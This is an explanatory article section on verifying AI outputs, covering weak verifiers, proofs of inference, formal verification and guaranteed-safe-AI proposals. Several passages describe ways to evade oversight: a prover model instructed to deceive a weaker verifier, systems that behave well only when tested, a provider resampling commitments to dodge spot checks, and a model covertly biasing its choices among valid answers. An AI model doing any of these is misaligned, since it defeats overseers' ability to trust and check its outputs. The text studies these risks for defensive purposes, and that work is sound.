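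The verdict can become useless when the questions are too hard for the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without change but only 25% of its right ones. Chance could explain the difference, but the verdict clearly didn't help. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. On the same questions, the verdict was still useful with a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With that pair, 59% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 31% of the rest.

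These tests assume that the prover defends the answer it considers best. In another test from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 cases (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. The test covered only two sets of instructions, and a prover trained to deceive Haiku might succeed much more often.

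### A person as the verifier

Someone who reads a model's argument may miss an error, either because the check they choose can't reveal it or because they carry out the check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a bound that covers both. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes one round with probability at most

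q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed that the product of their q̄ values is at most a chosen limit δ. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the prover adapts to every question. If an honest model answers each question well enough with probability at least a, the person accepts a true claim after n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Each extra check therefore adds protection against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected.

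Freivalds' test of a matrix product suits this method because one check catches a wrong product at least half the time. If the person makes a mistake in fewer than one check in a hundred, five checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%. With a equal to 0.99, the person accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact check, but a person with a 6.2% chance of making a mistake could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. The person's error rates here are assumed, not measured.

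Like the spot checks in the previous section, the method works badly when one small error makes the whole claim false. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random in each round, correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, q is 0.99 and q̄ is 0.991. To reduce δ to 5%, the organiser needs 332 successful checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then below one in a quadrillion, though the real chance would be higher because not every mistake leads to a rejection. Checking every requirement twice takes only 200 checks and would miss a single broken requirement about 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

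Someone also has to justify the value of c, which must hold whatever the model says. A dishonest model could give accurate replies in a form that makes mistakes more likely, so an average success rate from a study of other people wouldn't show that c holds. Nobody has yet tested this protocol with people, and the experiments above used models as verifiers without the prescribed checks.

### The three kinds of verifier compared

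| | Fixed program | Trained verifier | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can cover | those with a formal specification and practical proofs | informal tasks too, if it has the knowledge or enough labelled examples to learn from | informal tasks too, within the person's knowledge and time |
| Limit on accepting wrong answers | a proved bound, s | a rate measured against particular provers | a proved bound if q and c are known, otherwise a measured rate |
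| Against a prover stronger than those tested | the same bound, if the proof system is sound against every prover | the error rate may rise without warning | the bound holds only if the prover can't push c below its assumed value |

### Are weaker guarantees worth having?

For many tasks, the only verifiers available are fallible. Sedoc and colleagues suggest reporting the answers that pass and sending the rest to a stronger model or a person. In their test with the two GPT models, this would have left 57% of the questions for further review, and about 2% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. That could suit a company that answers thousands of routine questions and can correct mistakes later.

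The 2% applies to a prover that tries to be right. In the deception test, every answer that Haiku accepted was wrong, because Sonnet was defending only wrong answers. The user would have seen the same verdict for these answers as for honest ones. Repeated attempts would raise a deceptive prover's chances of getting a wrong answer accepted.

Weak verifiers also tend to fail on the hardest questions, where people need them most. Sedoc and colleagues say that the loss of a useful signal on Humanity's Last Exam is a warning people can use without knowing the correct answers. But they detected the loss by comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the rest, which requires an answer key. Someone with a new and very hard question may not notice that the verifier's signal is no longer useful.

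Training a verifier has a similar limitation. Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers, so a verifier for questions that nobody can answer would have to generalise from easier ones. The training also produces a model that is good at misleading weaker judges, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that it could manipulate people too.

These objections matter most when accepting one mistake would do serious harm, or when the prover is much stronger than those used in testing. Even then, a fallible verifier can judge the part of a task that can't be checked formally. For the Python program, a person or trained model could judge whether a formal specification matches the company's description, and a proof checker could confirm that the code meets the specification.

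## Can a proof certify the model and not only one answer?

The proofs described so far support a single answer, no matter which model produced it. A customer may also want to know which model answered, or whether that model behaves acceptably whatever people ask it. Proving one of these three claims doesn't prove either of the others.

Suppose a company pays for a model called M and asks it for the gcd of 212 and 159.

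- **The answer is correct.** The reply is 53, with the coefficients 1 and −1, and the gcd verifier accepts it. A much cheaper model could have sent the same reply, and M might still give dangerous advice in answer to the next question.
- **The answer came from M.** The reply is 51, and the provider proves that M really produced it. The proof is valid and the answer is wrong.
- **M behaves acceptably on all inputs.** Someone proves that M never gives a gcd larger than the smaller of the two numbers. That would also be true of a model that always answered 1, and it doesn't show that M wrote this reply.

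If one proof showed that M computes every gcd correctly, and another showed that the reply came from M, the reply would have to be correct. Similarly, an evaluator's safety report on M is useful to customers only if M is the model that answers them.

### How a proof of inference works

*Inference* means running a trained model on an input. A *proof of inference* establishes that a particular set of weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, turns a given prompt into a given reply. It uses the same tools as the arguments described earlier:

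1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that stops it from changing them later.
2. A public specification describes the model's computation as a circuit of additions, multiplications and table lookups.
3. The provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges. It derives the challenges from a hash function, so it can send the whole proof at once.
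4. The customer's program checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It doesn't need the weights.

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which suits sum-check. To check that C = AB, the verifier picks random points u and v, and the prover shows that

C(u,v) = Σₖ A(u,k) × B(k,v).

Here C(u,v) is a random weighted sum of all the entries of C, A(u,k) is a random weighted sum of the entries in column k of A, and B(k,v) is a random weighted sum of the entries in row k of B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system of this kind for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. For 4,096 tokens, one step in each layer multiplies a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix, which takes about 5.8 × 10^11 multiplications. The prover's extra work for this product grows only with the number of entries in the two matrices,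 about 1.6 × 10^8.

Steps such as rounding don't reduce to sums of products, so the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. For a 16,384-token text, Sable commits to about 600 billion values and makes about 700 billion lookups, which helps explain why proving takes so much longer than running the model.

Arithmetic modulo a prime p can also let a prover cheat, because numbers that differ by p count as equal. Solberg limits the size of every intermediate value so that no calculation can reach p, which is about 2.1 billion in Sable. The lookup check needs a similar precaution. For a random Z, it adds up 1/(Z − a) for every value a that the prover looked up and compares the total with one computed from the table. If a prover used the same false value p times, its fractions would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, and the check would miss them. Sable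 avoids this by checking the lookups in groups smaller than p.

### Model sizes and costs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a system called zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds, according to Solberg. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it had tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

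Other work gives figures for models of other sizes. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports results for a tiny model on a laptop. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proved the scores of *reward models*, which rate other models' replies. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a small part of the computation.

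| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 22 s | – | – |
| Jolt Atlas | 0.25 million parameters | 14 s | – | 0.5 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| VRMaaS | reward models, 1 to 8 billion | 50 to 206 s | – | 1.9 to 5.1 s |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2, 70 billion, with 5 of 163 parts proved | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 46 s |
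| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, 1,024 tokens | about 9 s on average, at 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama 4 model. Progress has been fast, although the systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

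Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. With this overhead, a provider could prove the replies that an auditor asks about, but probably not every reply it sends.

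### The gap between the proved model and the served model

A proof of inference needs exact arithmetic, but companies usually run their models in *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds after each step. The result therefore depends on the order of the steps. In the common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

Sable and FlashProve therefore prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's team compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the choices of its whole-number model, and none matched at every position. Even a low rate of mismatches can cause this. If 7% of positions differ independently, fewer than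 one in a thousand 100-token replies will match at every position.

To use such a proof, the provider has to serve the whole-number version of the model, so customers need to know how well that version performs. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The provider keeps running its floating-point model, and the proof covers randomly chosen pieces of the computation, with an allowance for rounding errors. The resulting claim is much weaker. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

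Sampling also limits Lim and Yong's result for the 70-billion-parameter model. Their proof covered the first and last parts of the computation and three of the 161 others, so a single false part among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being checked. If the provider's own commitments determine the sample, the provider can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that an auditor or a public source of randomness choose the sample after the provider has committed.

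The customer also needs the right commitment because, as Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies "particular weights, not a marketing name". If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them. If the weights are secret, someone the customer trusts, such as an outside evaluator, has to confirm which model the commitment belongs to.

The proof must also identify the request it belongs to. Liao and colleagues changed the details around an ordinary proof of inference, such as which request it belonged to, in six ways. The proof remained valid each time, so they built a system that ties these details to the proof. They add that even this system doesn't show that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

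Despite these limits, regulators and safety evaluators could use a proof of inference to confirm that the public is getting the model that was tested. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic hopes such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

### What these proofs assume

All these systems are arguments, which means they are sound only if the provider can't break the cryptography. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^−103, small enough to make repeated attempts harmless, but the calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random. Lim and Yong's system also relies on public parameters made from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number might be able to prove false statements. They generated the parameters themselves for their tests, which is good enough for measuring speed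 but not for real use.

The code can also contain bugs. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. Trail of Bits found bugs in the program whose run the proof certified, then produced a valid proof that it had an even more efficient algorithm, which it did not have.

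FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound and wrote a slow Lean verifier that accepts only statements the theorem covers. Their fast C++ verifier has no such proof, though the two verifiers agreed on every test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

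### Proofs about a whole region of inputs

A different kind of proof covers every input in some range. Take a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x).

Neural networks commonly use the function max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here y is always 1 because both terms grow at the same rate. Suppose we want to prove that y is always above 0.7.

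A quick method bounds each term separately. The first term is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1 − 1 = 0. That bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second, and no single x gives both.

We can tighten the bound by cutting the range into k equal pieces and treating each separately. It then becomes 1 − 1/k, so four pieces give 0.75, which is enough. To prove that y is at least 0.99, we would need 100 pieces. With ten inputs, cutting each range into four makes about a million pieces.

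An exact method instead splits each max into two cases, depending on whether the number inside is positive. This gives a tight answer, but a network with n such units can have up to 2^n combinations of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that finding an input that breaks a given rule is NP-complete for networks of this type. So if NP and coNP differ, some proofs that no such input exists must be extremely long.

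Their solver could still handle small networks by ruling out most of the combinations early. They tested it on 300-unit networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One rule was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Tools have improved a lot since then. The yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, VNN-COMP, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but Llama 4 Maverick has almost 3,000 times as many. The proofs for image classifiers also cover only small changes to particular pictures, so they don't show that the network is right about a new picture. Hammond and Adam-Day write that traditional verification has failed to scale to the most powerful systems, which they give as one reason to look for other methods.

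The region and the rule are also hard to define for language models. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, there are about 10^5182 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An exact rule such as "the reply is never longer than 500 tokens" is easy to write, but nobody has a formula for "the reply is never harmful".

Rounding also causes problems here. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the verifier may make rounding errors of its own. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network that a supposedly exact verifier wrongly certified as robust. The same year, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that it wouldn't. A proof about a whole-number network, such as the versions that Sable and FlashProve use, could avoid these problems if the verifier also used exact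 arithmetic.

### Compact proofs of a model's accuracy

A proof about a model is usually shorter if it uses some understanding of how the model works. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

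The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. This gives the model's exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, it takes 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof might use the explanation that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it. In a simplified version, the verifier would check the attention for 64 × 64 pairs of numbers and the copying for 64 numbers, a total of 4,160 checks.

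*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier takes the model's weights and an explanation, and calculates a bound that holds in the worst case. A mistaken explanation can't make the bound false, but it will usually make it loose. Researchers can therefore judge how well the explanation fits the model by how tight the bound is.

Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identified "structureless errors", small deviations from the explanation with no usable pattern, as a main cause. Suppose the correct number leads by 3 points, and 64 deviations can each change the lead by up to 0.1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the lead by less than 1 point. But a worst-case proof has to assume that they all favour the wrong number, which would change the lead by 6.4 points, so the proof can't show that the model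 is right.

Gross and colleagues studied only single-layer models without *multilayer perceptrons*, which contain a large share of the parameters in most language models. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. That could make the method work for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof.

Even a tight bound of this kind concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't limit what the model does on the inputs it gets wrong.

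### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system is safe in the world where people use it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that people consider acceptable
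- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, suppose a neural network controls the valve of a water tank that overflows at 100 centimetres. According to the world model, each minute up to 3 centimetres of water flow in and an open valve lets out 5 centimetres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The verifier first proves, as in the previous examples, that the network opens the valve whenever the level is above 90 centimetres.

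If the level is 90 or lower, it can reach at most 93 in the next minute. If it is above 90, the valve is open and the level falls by at least 2. So a tank that starts at 93 or below never rises above 93.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proved limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation. They want society to decide, ideally through collective deliberation, how much risk is acceptable.

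Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only then. They note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing.

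### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the world model may not match reality. If a storm brings 8 centimetres of water a minute, the tank overflows even though the theorem about it is still true. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complex to model or measure well enough for a proof.

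Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should be cautious and, where possible, allow for more than will actually happen. It can also combine several theories about how the world works. But too much caution can rule out every controller. If the tank's world model allows for a storm that adds 8 centimetres of water a minute, the level can rise by 3 centimetres a minute even with the valve open, so no controller can pass. The engineers could instead use a probability, such as a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a storm that large. That figure would have to come from weather records, and the guarantee would be only as good as those records.

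Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest defining it for particular settings or using several specifications at once. This seems workable for a water tank or a power grid. For an assistant that answers questions on any subject, a specification covering every kind of harm would be very difficult to write or check.

A large model can design a small controller for the tank, and the verifier then needs to check only the controller. This avoids a further objection, that verifiers can't handle large models, but the guarantee covers the controller and not the model that designed it. Paradise connects the proposal with *containment*, in which a verifier checks the model's output before it reaches the people who use it.

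AI models can now produce proofs with millions of lines, which weakens the practical objection that proofs take too much work to write. AI has helped less with determining whether a world model is accurate, because that requires measurements as well as reasoning.

Several projects have followed the proposal. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop the mathematical tools and try them in limited settings. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, founded LawZero in 2025. It aims to build an AI system that estimates how likely another system's actions are to cause harm and doesn't act on its own. The estimate would come from a trained model, so it would be closer to a judgment from the trained verifiers in the previous section than to a proof. No developer has published a guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues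 describe for a general-purpose model.

### The model's choice among correct answers

Even a perfect specification can leave the model a choice of valid answers. Suppose a hospital asks for a weekly rota in which every shift has enough nurses and nobody works more than five days. Thousands of rotas may meet these conditions. The model might return one that gives the same nurse every weekend shift, perhaps because of a pattern it learned in training. The verifier accepts this rota just as it would accept a fair one, and the proof doesn't show why the model chose it.

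A specification can leave the model a lot of freedom. If N outputs meet the specification, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits of information that the specification doesn't control. In the earlier example of sorting customers by surname, 20 people called Smith can appear in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, so the choice of order can carry up to about 61 bits. Over many answers, a model could use such choices to consistently favour someone without ever giving an incorrect answer.

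The hospital can reduce this freedom by adding conditions, such as an equal number of weekend shifts for everyone. It could remove the freedom completely by asking for the valid rota that comes first in alphabetical order. But the prover would then have to show that no earlier rota is valid, and a claim that something doesn't exist may have no short certificate. An easier method is to ask for several valid rotas and have a trusted program pick one at random, though the model still chooses which ones to offer.

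A proof of inference can limit the provider's influence on the choice. In Sable, the random numbers that select each token depend on a number from the customer, so the provider can't run the model repeatedly and send the reply it prefers. But if the weights favour certain rotas, the proof only confirms that the provider used those weights. Inspecting the model or filtering its inputs and outputs may not reveal this bias either, because under standard cryptographic assumptions there are limits to what a weaker party can detect with these methods.
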